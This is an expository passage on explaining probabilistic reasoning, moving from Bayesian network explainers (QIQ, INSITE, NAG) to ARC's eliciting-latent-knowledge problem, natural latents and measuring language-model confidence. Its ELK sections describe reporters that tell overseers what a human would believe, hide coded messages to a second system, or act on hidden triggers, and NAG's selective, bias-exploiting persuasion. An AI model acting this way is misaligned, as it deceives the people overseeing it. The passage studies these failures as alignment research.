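QIQ, the program that explains by comparing scenarios, relies on a few scenarios having most of the probability. Henrion and Druzdzel thought that many real cases were like Harry's, where two to four scenarios are enough, but the number needed depends on the network. Suppose the scenarios with a cold also involved ten independent events, each with a 90 percent chance of turning out the usual way. The scenario in which all ten did would have 35 percent of the cold scenarios' total probability, and no other would have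 more than 4 percent. If QIQ described only the scenarios above its 10 percent cut-off, it would describe one and leave 65 percent under "other". To get "other" below 15 percent, it would have to describe 38.

### When weak findings decide the result

Leaving out all the small effects is risky because they add up. Suppose 20 percent of the patients at a clinic have a certain disease. One patient has a negative blood test, a result four times as probable without the disease as with it. The patient also has seven minor symptoms, each 1.4 times as probable with the disease as without it. All eight findings are independent, given whether the patient has the disease.

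| Findings included | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Blood test | 0.06 |
| Seven symptoms | 0.72 |
| Blood test and six symptoms | 0.32 |
| Blood test and seven symptoms | 0.40 |

A program that omits the findings one at a time, and ignores changes of less than ten percentage points, would report only the blood test. Omitting the test would raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.72, but omitting any one symptom would lower it only to 0.32. The physician would see that the findings had doubled the probability from 0.20 to 0.40, but the only reason shown would be a finding that counts against the disease.

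Measured as weights of evidence, each symptom counts for 0.15 and the blood test for −0.60. The symptoms add up to 1.02, which outweighs the test. A threshold applied to each finding separately does not limit this total. A rule by Solomon Shimony, described by Lacave and Díez, has the same weakness. It treats a variable as irrelevant if it changes the probability of the evidence by no more than a set tolerance.

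INSITE's final check would catch the error, because it tests the omitted findings together, and dropping all seven symptoms lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.06. But a search for the smallest sufficient set of findings could then keep only two symptoms. Those two alone give a probability of 0.33, because the blood test and the other five symptoms nearly cancel out, as the paw marks and the barking do for Harry.

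A better rule is to apply the threshold to the combined effect of everything the program leaves out, and to print that effect. The explanation could list the blood test and add that seven minor symptoms together raise the probability from 0.06 to 0.40. This takes one extra calculation, and a physician who doubts the combined effect can ask to see the symptoms.

### Rebuilding the answer from the explanation

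If an explanation contains the reasons for a result, someone who has only the prior and the explanation should be able to work out the result. Sevilla used this idea to test factor arguments, which are routes from findings to a target. Each argument's strength comes from the probability tables along its route. The test picks some findings and a target at random, extracts the arguments, and multiplies the target's prior odds by each argument's strength, expressed as a ratio. It then compares the resulting probability with the network's own.

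The network's own answer came from message passing, an algorithm in which each variable and table repeatedly sends each neighbour a summary of the evidence received from its other neighbours, until the messages stop changing. Sevilla ran 200 random queries on ASIA, the chest-disease network, and 200 on ALARM. As a baseline, Sevilla also measured the error from ignoring the evidence and giving the prior. The errors below are in percentage points.

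| Network | Estimate | Median error | Mean error | Error exceeded in 5% of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | Rebuilt from the arguments | 5.0 | 7.8 | 27.8 |
| ASIA | Prior | 5.5 | 17.2 | 87.0 |
| ALARM | Rebuilt from the arguments | 3.4 | 8.6 | 37.3 |
| ALARM | Prior | 10.7 | 22.4 | 81.8 |

The arguments cut the average error by more than half in both networks, mostly by avoiding the worst mistakes. They helped much less when error is measured in odds. In ALARM, the median error in the logarithm of the odds was 1.63 with the arguments and 1.62 with the prior, so the odds were typically wrong by a factor of about five either way. Although an error of that size is large in percentage points when the probability is near one half, for a rare complication it is the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200. That difference hardly shows in the table, but it could change a physician's decision.

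Sevilla concludes that the arguments are inaccurate but "qualitatively right". Beating the prior is only indirect evidence for this. A more direct test would be to count how often the arguments and the network move the belief in the same direction. Until someone does this, users can treat the arguments as a list of considerations to check, but they shouldn't use labels such as "strong inference" to judge how far the belief ought to have moved.

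The same test shows the method's error in Harry's case. The factor arguments for his three findings multiply to 2.1 to 1 in favour of a cold. Applied to prior odds of 0.087, that ratio gives a probability of 0.15, which is closer to the prior of 0.08 than to the posterior of 0.45.

The test needs no participants, so a developer can run it on thousands of cases before any user sees an explanation. A poor score shows that something is missing or has the wrong strength, but not which. Sevilla suspects that the limits on the search caused the poor score in ALARM. The reference may also be slightly inaccurate, because message passing is exact only if there is a single route between any two variables, and both networks have several.

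A developer learns less from a good score than from a poor one, because an explanation can match the network's result without showing how the network reached it. An explanation that printed only the posterior would score perfectly, and so would Harry's balance sheet, because its weights add up to the exact result. To catch such cases, a developer can remove a finding from both the network and the explanation and check that the two still agree. If Harry crosses the paw marks off the balance sheet, the remaining entries give a cold a probability of 0.71, but the network gives 0.52, because without the paw marks the barking no longer affects the probability of a cold.

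### Reasons the program never used

The rules MYCIN printed were at least ones it had applied. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, object that such traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it, and propose treating explanation as a separate problem. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe how Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, works. The expert system supplies clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects some of them. A second program uses its own knowledge of the subject to build a justification around the selected clues, and another module puts it into English.

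An explanation may differ a good deal from the original reasoning. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, suggests that if an expert system's method is too complicated for a user, the explanation could substitute a more understandable one. Human experts do something similar, because they often can't remember how they solved a problem and so combine what they do remember with other knowledge, such as textbook knowledge. Wick thinks this freedom may partly account for the quality of human explanations. It is also a reason for caution, because an expert who has forgotten how they reached a diagnosis may sincerely offer a textbook reason that played no part in it.

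Scenarios are a mild case of reconstruction. A program that uses message passing never lists or compares stories, but QIQ explains its results with them. This does little harm, because the scenarios come from the same graph and tables as the posterior, and their probabilities must add up to it. If the network has a missing arrow or a wrong table entry, the scenarios have the same fault, so Harry can still find it. Users of a Bayesian network mostly need to check its assumptions, and every exact method uses the same ones.

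An explainer with its own knowledge gives no such guarantee. Suppose someone has typed a wrong number into a program's tables, so that it assigns a very high probability of pneumonia to anyone over 70. The program diagnoses pneumonia in an elderly patient who does have it, and the explainer cites the patient's cough and fever. The physician agrees with these reasons and has no warning that the program will give the same diagnosis to a healthy 75-year-old.

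Whether this matters depends on what the physician wants to know. The cough and the fever are good reasons to treat the first patient, whatever the program did, but they don't justify relying on the program for the next one. In their review of Bayesian networks, Lacave and Díez similarly recommend checking the steps even of correct results, since a wrong argument can lead to the right conclusion by accident. The same concern applies to the reasons that language models write for their answers.

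Wick adds that when an expert system has learned a rule from experience, trying to justify the rule by other means may reveal exceptions that the learning process missed. This is a good argument for comparing the two lines of reasoning. But it works only if the explainer can fail to find a justification and reports the failure, because an explainer that always produces its most plausible story would hide the exceptions.

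The removal test for balance sheets also works here. If the diagnosis depends on the cough, deleting the cough from the findings should lower the probability of pneumonia. In the example the probability would hardly change, and the physician would learn that the explanation does not describe what the diagnosis was based on.

### One network for the facts and one for the listener

If an explanation doesn't have to follow the computation, its designer can choose reasons that suit the listener. *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis* (Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, 1998) describes the Nice Argument Generator, or NAG, which does this with two Bayesian networks. The "normative model" contains the system's best understanding of the subject, and the "user model" contains the listener's presumed beliefs. A "nice" argument supports its conclusion in both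 models.

NAG starts with a proposition to argue for and a target range of belief in it, such as 0.5 to 0.6, for each of two networks. It builds an argument from propositions and links that the networks share, then calculates how far the argument would move the belief in each. If either belief is outside its range, NAG looks for more evidence and tries again. When both are within range, it deletes whatever it can from the argument without moving either belief out of range.

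NAG also saves time by using only the parts of each network closely associated with the topic. On a finance network with 120 variables, this reduced the average time to produce an argument from 131 seconds to 33. Across five test subjects, NAG produced the same argument with and without the shortcut in all but one run. Zukerman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the rest of the network makes the estimates of belief less accurate.

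The case for fitting an explanation to the listener is strong. A physician who uses likelihood ratios every day and a patient who has never heard of them need different accounts of the same result. In their 2004 review, Lacave and Díez cite the view that explanations poorly matched to their users may be worse than none. In an earlier review, they complain that methods for Bayesian networks didn't even distinguish novices from experts, although some rule-based systems had kept a model of each user's knowledge and updated it during the conversation.

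A model of the listener also helps a program decide what to leave out. In *Deciding What Not to Say*, McConachy, Korb and Zukerman use the example of Phobos, a fictional country that may be building nuclear weapons. The evidence includes reconnaissance reports on its reactors. NAG can omit the intermediate step that Phobos is building reactors, because the listener will have just read about the reports and the step follows almost directly from them.

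The listener's mistakes are harder to deal with. *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation*, by Korb, McConachy and Zukerman, includes three common errors in its user model: overrating evidence for what one already believes, exaggerating how likely frequent events are, and neglecting base rates. The paper illustrates base-rate neglect, also the error in the drug-test example, with a puzzle about a city where 85 percent of the cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80 percent of the time reports that the cab in a hit-and-run was Blue. The probability that it was Blue is 0.41, but most people answer 0.8.

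A program that can predict this error can help the listener avoid it. Korb and colleagues cite evidence that people take the base rate into account when they read that Green cabs cause 85 percent of cab accidents, rather than that 85 percent of cabs are Green. But the program could also use the prediction to mislead. It could convince someone that the cab was Blue just by mentioning the witness and letting the listener forget the base rate. NAG has a setting called the "system attitude" that determines how far it may exploit such weaknesses. The normative model limits how much the program can mislead, because the argument has to reach its target in that model as well as in the user model. A system that consulted only the user model would be a human simulator, which reports what a human observer would conclude.

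### Persuading without informing

Even with exploitation switched off, NAG's pruning can mislead. McConachy and colleagues let NAG remove both premises that hardly affect the conclusion and lines of reasoning that take the belief outside its target range. Suppose Harry's beliefs match the sneeze network, and someone asks NAG to argue that he has a cold, with both ranges set at 0.5 to 0.6. Given his three findings, the probability of a cold is 0.45, which is too low. Without the paw marks, it is 0.52, so NAG can drop them. The barking then has no effect, so NAG can drop that too. Harry reads only that he is sneezing and that colds cause sneezing.

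With a target of 0.2 to 0.3, the same rules could remove the barking instead. Harry would then read about the sneezing and the paw marks and conclude that he probably has no cold, even though the observations had not changed. Both arguments would pass NAG's test of soundness, because after each deletion NAG recalculates the belief from what remains of the argument. An adequate test would compare the result with the normative model's belief given all the evidence.

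NAG's own main example, an argument that a large asteroid struck the Earth about 65 million years ago, also leaves out good evidence. NAG omits a line of reasoning that starts from the discovery of a giant crater in the Gulf of Mexico, because the argument reaches the target ranges without it. A reader who only needs convincing loses nothing, but one who wants to know how strong the case is, or who later comes to doubt another premise, would want to hear about the crater.

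*Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System*, by Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues, describes a later version of NAG that lets users question its argument. They can exclude a proposition, ask for support for one, or ask what would follow if its probability were different. In a fictional murder case, NAG first argues that a suspect called Itchy is very probably innocent, mainly because he had no opportunity. When a user asks what would happen if there were an even chance that Itchy had been outside the victim's window, the new argument supports his innocence only weakly. The user learns from this change how much the conclusion depends on that step, which the original argument didn't reveal.

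This version of NAG can also present an argument that lacks good support. If NAG can't find an argument that works in both networks, it adds propositions found only in the normative model and assumes that the user accepts them unless the user questions them. If that fails, it argues for the opposite conclusion. As a last resort, it presents the strongest argument it has found for either side. The researchers chose this over returning no argument because users of an earlier version had suggested it. But users can reasonably assume that any argument they receive is a good one, so NAG should tell them when it has missed its targets.

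The user tests measured persuasion. Zukerman and colleagues asked 32 people online for their beliefs before and after they read an argument about the asteroid. Of those who started with no opinion or a wrong one, 58 percent came to believe in the impact and 92.5 percent came to believe that iridium is abundant in asteroids. Only the shift on iridium was statistically significant. McConachy and colleagues take the shifts as a sign that pruning does little to reduce the arguments' effectiveness. They may be right, but readers might have been persuaded just as easily of a false conclusion, and nobody tested whether they could tell which premises mattered.

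A program that explains a network's posterior should aim to bring the listener to that posterior, calculated from all the findings. It can adapt the wording, order and amount of detail to the listener, and skip steps the listener already knows, but it should not choose which findings to mention by whether they support the conclusion. An experiment could check this by showing people the omitted findings after they have read the explanation and given their own estimate. If Harry has read only about the sneezing and the paw marks, learning about the barking should move his estimate from 0.27 to 0.45, and a shift that large would show that the explanation had left out something he needed.

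## What if nobody has labelled the model's variables?

The Nice Argument Generator could compare its own model with a listener's because programmers had written both in the same vocabulary. For the other Bayesian network programs, people had also named the variables, so QIQ could print "cat causing allergy", and had filled in tables that a user could read. If a user doubted a result, INSITE could delete a finding and recalculate the posterior. Each explainer was also fixed code, so its author knew how it chose what to print.

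A large neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Training determines what they represent, and no programmer has labelled them. If the network represents a dog, it may do so through a pattern across thousands of activations that also serve other purposes, and no table gives the probability that a dog is present. Deleting part of the input and running the network again only produces another output, such as a predicted video, not a belief. Nobody can write an explainer by hand for variables that nobody has identified. Researchers can train one instead, but then they have to find out what it has learned to do.

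### A diamond and a camera

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In the 2021 report of the same name, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its core is a predictor, which takes the video so far from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system searches through many sequences of actions for one whose predicted video looks good to people.

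A thief who puts a screen in front of the camera, or swaps the diamond for a fake, can also produce a video that looks good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take the screen or the fake into account somewhere in its calculations. This is latent knowledge, because the predictor represents the theft but its ordinary output doesn't show it. More cameras would help only until the search found a plan that made the video from all of them look good.

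ARC's proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output stage that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, but they can only hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human reason with different Bayesian networks. The human's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is there. A direct translator works out the values of the human's variables from the predictor's, here by finding the points that contain the diamond. A human simulator takes only the actions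 and the video from the predictor and calculates what a person who saw them would conclude.

ARC acknowledges that no real neural network is this tidy, but argues that a training method should at least work in the tidy case, because a messier model would probably make honest reporting harder. That seems right for a method meant to work on any model, but it doesn't show that the failures ARC describes are likely in practice.

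### What Harry can't hear

Suppose Harry has sneezed and seen the paw marks, and asks a machine how likely it is that he has a cold. The machine has a microphone in the next room that has picked up barking Harry can't hear. Harry is now the overseer, and the microphone represents anything the machine's model takes into account but his doesn't.

The machine's network makes the same predictions as the sneeze network, but it has one unlabelled variable with four values in place of separate variables for the cat and the dog. After the barking, the four values have probabilities of 0, 0, 0.38 and 0.62. A direct translator treats the third value as "only a dog" and the fourth as "a dog and a cat". It therefore puts the probability of a dog at 1.00 and of a cat at 0.62, and reports 0.45 for the cold. A human simulator ignores this variable and calculates what Harry would believe, which is 0.18 for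 the dog and 0.27 for the cold.

| What the machine has observed | What Harry has observed | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | The same | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Sneezing, paw marks | The same | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | The same | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sneezing, barking | Sneezing | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | Sneezing, paw marks | 0.45 | 0.27 |

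(In the first two rows the microphone is off, because silence would be evidence against a dog.)

If Harry trains the reporter only on cases where he has all the evidence, as in the first three rows, both reporters get every answer right, so more cases like these would not help him tell them apart. In the fourth row, the machine has heard barking that Harry hasn't, but both reporters still give the same answer about the cold, because the barking matters only once someone has seen the paw marks.

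They give different answers in the last row, but Harry can't supply the right answer there. If he labels the case with his own belief of 0.27, training will favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that any mistake in the labels has this effect, because a human simulator reproduces the mistake.

A laboratory test for colds would solve Harry's problem. On days like the one in the last row, the test would come back positive 45 percent of the time, so the direct translator's answers would score better. If each answer scores the base-10 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, the average advantage is 0.033 per day. This equals the penalty that INSITE assigns to leaving out the barking. At that rate, Harry would need about 40 such days for the results to favour the direct translator by 20 to 1. In the vault, no such test exists in the cases that matter,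 because the thief has left nothing for people to find.

### Remedies and counterexamples

ARC treats the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where the training would produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator. One such case is enough to reject the proposal.

An obvious proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case truthfully. In Harry's house, a friend could hide a dog in the next room and label the cases. A reporter that copies Harry's guesses would then do badly. But training could produce a reporter that reasons perfectly within the human network and considers every trick a person could think of. That reporter would fail only where the network is missing something. For example,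 if neither Harry nor his friend knows that dogs leave paw marks, even perfect reasoning in their network gives 0.27 after the barking.

AI assistants might teach people what their own Bayesian network lacks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that learning to explain may take much more compute than learning to predict. They compare a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the system that explains takes far more compute to train, developers may use only the one that predicts, and people will lack the knowledge they need to label the hardest cases.

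Another approach penalises the reporter for being complicated. A human simulator for the sneeze network must contain its ten probabilities and a procedure for combining them, while a direct translator may only need to find the variable for the cold. But the translator's advantage depends on the size of the machine's model. If the machine represents the house as billions of measurements of light and sound, translating them into "cold" and "dog" could take far more rules than the ten probabilities, while the human simulator would stay the same size.

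ARC considers penalising computing time more promising, because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has done. But the predictor may compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Suppose a robber permanently rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the robber controls the camera, a reporter that gives the answer people will believe can answer "safe", whatever happens next. A direct translator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

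#### Rewarding varied answers

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, for a total of $274,000 including honorable mentions. Several proposals started from the fact that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever people would see the same thing, while a direct translator's answers change with what is really happening. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more.

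In Harry's case, the reward seems to work at first. On days when he has sneezed and seen paw marks, a human simulator always answers 0.27. With the microphone on, a direct translator answers 0.45 if there is barking (9 percent of those days) and 0.25 if there isn't.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It could use a digit in the machine's activations that has nothing to do with colds to pick one of the scenarios that fit what Harry has seen, choosing each with the probability he would give it. It would then answer "cold" on 27 percent of the days. The variance of these answers is about 60 times that of the direct translator's, so the reporter earns a larger reward even though its answers are unrelated to the barking. Follow-up questions wouldn't expose it, because the scenario it picked also gives consistent answers about the cat, the dog and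 the allergy.

Many entrants tried to repair the idea by rewarding answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers are less useful, but the reporter could still use its answers as a code. Whenever people are unsure and can't check, such as about which chair the dog slept on, the reporter can use its answer to send the second system a message instead of telling the truth. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to versions that ruled out the simplest codes, because defeating those versions took an additional pessimistic assumption about the world.

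#### Changing the model's state

Another prize-winning idea resembles the removal test, in which a developer deletes a finding from both a network and its explanation. Researchers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer from "there is a dog" to "there is no dog". They would then rerun the rest of the predictor's calculation and ask the reporter more questions. If the reporter has found the variable for the dog, its other answers should change in sensible ways.

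The removal test works because everyone can see which finding to delete. With an unlabelled model, the reporter itself determines what counts as "the dog", so a bad reporter can pass. It could monitor one small part of the predictor's state and act as a human simulator while that part looks normal. When that part has an unusual value, the reporter could treat the value as a coded instruction, such as "suppose there is no dog", and calculate what a person would say under that supposition. The smallest change that alters the answer is then a change to this coded value. The resulting answers look sensible because they come from the human's network.

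A reporter like this seems unlikely to arise by accident, as do several of ARC's other counterexamples. They show that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. Christiano and colleagues defend their strict standard by arguing that methods that work on today's systems could fail with little warning soon after systems surpass people. They add that they can reject many ideas on paper in the time it takes to test one. Both are good reasons to look for a guarantee, but neither is a reason to avoid an imperfect method when the alternative is to rely on the predicted video alone.

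### When does a representation count as a belief?

A reporter could read the model's internal state correctly but read the wrong part of it. A model may represent many claims that it does not treat as true. For example, tracking what the thief and the guard each believe may help a model protect a diamond. A model could also consist of several parts that make separate estimates, none of which is the estimate it finally uses. If one of these usually matches the final estimate during training, a reporter could learn to read that one and give wrong answers later, when the two differ.

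Suppose the machine in Harry's house predicts both his health and his behaviour. It should use a probability of 0.45 that he has a cold when predicting whether he will have a fever tomorrow, but Harry's own probability of 0.27 when predicting whether he will buy cold tablets today, because he will act on what he believes. Both numbers are in the machine, and a reporter trained on cases where they match could learn to read either one.

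The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The representation should be accurate on subjects the model can be expected to know well. It should be coherent, so that related claims fit together. It should be uniform, with the model representing truth the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its behaviour.

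The first three criteria don't distinguish between Harry's two numbers. The 0.27 is accurate in the sense that he has a cold on 27 percent of the days when he sneezes and sees paw marks. It is coherent with his other beliefs, since they all come from one network, and the machine could represent his beliefs uniformly across many subjects. Use alone doesn't distinguish the numbers either, because the machine uses the 0.27 to predict what he buys. The criterion has to specify what the number is used for. The machine's own belief is the number it relies on to predict the things a cold would cause directly.

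Christiano and colleagues include this in their informal criteria for what a model "knows". The question must be about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand, and the model must be able to predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of the model's computation must also track the fact reliably, and the model must predict well because of that feature. For Harry's fever, the 0.45 meets this last condition, but the 0.27 doesn't. ARC uses the criteria to judge whether a counterexample is convincing, and doesn't offer them as a definition of knowledge or a test that anyone could run on a real network.

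One could also try to infer beliefs from behaviour rather than activations. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose almost as well as possible however one intervenes on their environment. In nearly all the decision problems the theorem covers, anyone who knows such an agent's goal can recover an approximate causal model from its choices. To do this, they gradually change the probability of some condition and record where the agent switches from one action to another.

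The theorem doesn't say whether the agent represents this model internally, and the method fails if the agent's goal is unknown. Suppose the machine recommends cold tablets to Harry. It might put the probability of a cold at 0.45 and recommend tablets whenever that probability exceeds 0.4, or it might put the probability at 0.27 and use a threshold of 0.2. His overseer would need further evidence to tell which of the two probabilities the machine relies on.

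### Which variables can be translated?

A direct translator can exist only if the machine's variables determine the human's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* when one modeller can be sure of this without seeing the other's model. In their setup, two modellers, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must account for all of the connection between the observations, so that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once its value is known. The paper calls this mediation.

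Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also meets a second condition, redundancy, which requires that *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine its value on their own. The temperature of a gas is an example, because any sizeable part of the gas is enough to determine it, and the detailed states of two distant parts are otherwise unrelated.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it, whatever Bob's variable is. Given the value of Bob's variable, the two observations are independent, but the value of Alice's variable read from *X*₁ must still always equal the value read from *X*₂. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's variable has a single value for each value of Bob's.

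The converse also holds. Bob can use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his hidden variable, since either one meets the mediation condition. For Alice's guarantee to cover these choices, each observation must determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice's variable only comes close to meeting both conditions, Bob's variable still nearly determines it, and the theorem limits the remaining uncertainty. When mediation holds exactly, the limit is twice the redundancy error, which is the uncertainty about Alice's variable after seeing only one of the observations.

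The dog in the sneeze network is not a natural latent for the barking and the paw marks. The barking and the paw marks are independent given the dog, so mediation holds. But the paw marks are weak evidence of the dog, because a cat could have made them. Knowing only whether there are paw marks reduces the uncertainty about the dog from 0.47 bits to 0.41 bits. The theorem's limit is then 0.82 bits, which is more than the initial uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing here.

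Longer recordings would change this. Suppose the microphone records for ten hours on each of two days, and a dog that lives in the house has a 50 percent chance of barking in any given hour. The dog would stay silent through a whole day's recording only about once in 1,000 days. Either recording is then almost enough to tell whether there is a dog, and the limit falls to about 0.003 bits. Any other model that makes the same predictions about the recordings, and explains the connection between the two days, must contain the dog in some form.

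This is encouraging for common objects that leave many separate traces, but it helps less with the diamond. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake once in 10,000 nights. If there are two cameras, the recordings from either one would leave only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the real diamond is there, so the theorem's limit would again be tiny. But the limit is an average over all nights, so a translation could satisfy it and still be wrong on every night with a theft.

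The theorem also assumes that both modellers make the same predictions about the chosen observations. This assumption fails wherever a machine predicts better than people, though it may still hold elsewhere. Wentworth and Lorell note that even if a translation exists, the two sides would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) suggests searching for a translation by ignoring the labels and looking for the mapping that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. If the machine had the same sneeze network as Harry but without labels, he could identify all seven variables, because each has a unique position among the arrows. He would find it harder to identify the variable that combines the cat and the dog, because no variable in his own network has the same position.

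### Progress by 2026

Levine describes natural latents as "a first answer" to the question of whether models that predict alike must have variables that can be translated into each other, and mentions Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation as another approach. Machine learning researchers have proved related results. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, study how a model can recover hidden concepts by comparing diverse observations. Squires (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, gives a general theorem for deciding when methods for extracting concepts from a neural network can identify the right ones.

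A looser definition of redundancy for natural latents allows the hidden variable to contain some randomness, as long as either observation alone gives as much information about it as both together. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out that such variables are relatively easy to find in data. It also announced a proof that whenever one exists, at least approximately, a natural latent in the strict sense does too. That proof contained an invalid step, but a new, computer-checked proof followed in August 2026.

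The new proof shows that the error grows by a factor of at most 1,771 when we move from the looser definition to the strict one. Later work reduced the factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the true figure is about 2. With a factor of 2, an error of 0.005 bits could grow only to 0.01 bits, but with a factor of 96 it could reach 0.48 bits, about as large as the whole initial uncertainty about Harry's dog.

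ARC has not found a way to train a reporter that works in the worst case. In 2021, Paul Christiano put the chance that this is possible at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. ARC now aims more broadly to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does, and to use the explanation to predict when its behaviour will change. For example, a model might tell the truth only when its computations indicate that it is in training.

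The Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal in 2025, as it explains in *Competing with sampling*. You can estimate a network's average output by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. ARC wants to estimate it by analysing the network's structure, without running it on any input. This resembles Sevilla's test of factor arguments, except that ARC's method also has to be more accurate than sampling.

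The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for one simple type of neural network when its layers are wide. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers, much as a program for Bayesian networks passes probabilities from variable to variable. But these networks have random weights and have learned nothing about the world, so they contain no beliefs to report.

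Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* describes the plan as two bets: that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano considers the first very likely and the second less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Christiano thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

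## How well can the beliefs of today's language models be read out?

While ARC looks for a method that works even in the worst case, other researchers are trying to read out what today's language models represent. They ask the model, train probes on its activations, train a second model to put the activations into words, or trace how internal features influence one another. Checking the results is the hard part, because nobody has a list of a language model's true beliefs. Instead, researchers have used questions that later events settle, built small cases where they can calculate the right belief, or planted a belief in a model to see whether a method finds it.

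### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The answer looks like the phrases that QIQ and Elsaesser's program printed. Those programs used a fixed rule to choose each phrase from a probability, but no such rule connects a language model's stated confidence to anything inside it.

A language model also gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these probabilities and the model's stated confidence are not interchangeable. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80 percent of the answers scored at 80 percent are correct. A model's token probabilities can be calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa.

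Small models' stated confidence is very unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and internal signals had a rank correlation of only 0.086, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

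The models often contain better information than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. One direction tracks whether the answer is accurate, and another, almost at right angles to it, tracks the confidence the model will state. Adjusting the activations so that the stated confidence matched the accuracy signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies internal circuits that inflate stated confidence, and intervening on them also improved calibration. Much of the overconfidence therefore seems to arise when the model reports its confidence, but users who see only the text can't correct for it.

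An overseer can also test a model's stated probabilities without knowing the truth, by checking whether they obey the rules of probability. Suppose Harry has just sneezed, and a model gives a probability of 0.37 that he will find paw marks. It gives a probability of 0.27 that he has a cold if he finds them, and 0.67 if he doesn't. To be coherent, its current probability that he has a cold must be 0.37 × 0.27 + 0.63 × 0.67, or about 0.52. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports tests of this kind on seven frontier models, whose coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent incoherence on a question was also a sign that the model's answer was wrong, so the test can help an overseer who cannot check the answer directly.

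An even simpler test is whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a deviation of 0.122 for the probabilities that the language model Qwen3.8-27B stated, and 0.293 for those taken from its first output token. Internal numbers are therefore not always more coherent than stated ones. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, had a smaller deviation of 0.064, but its probabilities for three options added up to about 1.14 instead of 1.

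The result may depend on whether the questions are in the same chat. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks a model about related future events both in separate chats and in a single chat. Separate chats test whether one set of beliefs could account for all the answers. In a single chat, the model's input includes its earlier answers, so it could pass just by keeping its new ones consistent with them.

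Coherence can't show whether a model is stating its own beliefs or a human's, since a model that simulates a human's answers can be coherent too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's probability judgments are incoherent in much the same ways as people's.

### Probes, and a posterior that researchers can calculate

A probe displays the value of one variable inside a language model, as Elvira's bars do for a Bayesian network. Elvira's programmers knew where each variable was, but researchers have to train a probe on examples to find a variable in a language model, usually by fitting a weighted sum of the activations to answers they already have.

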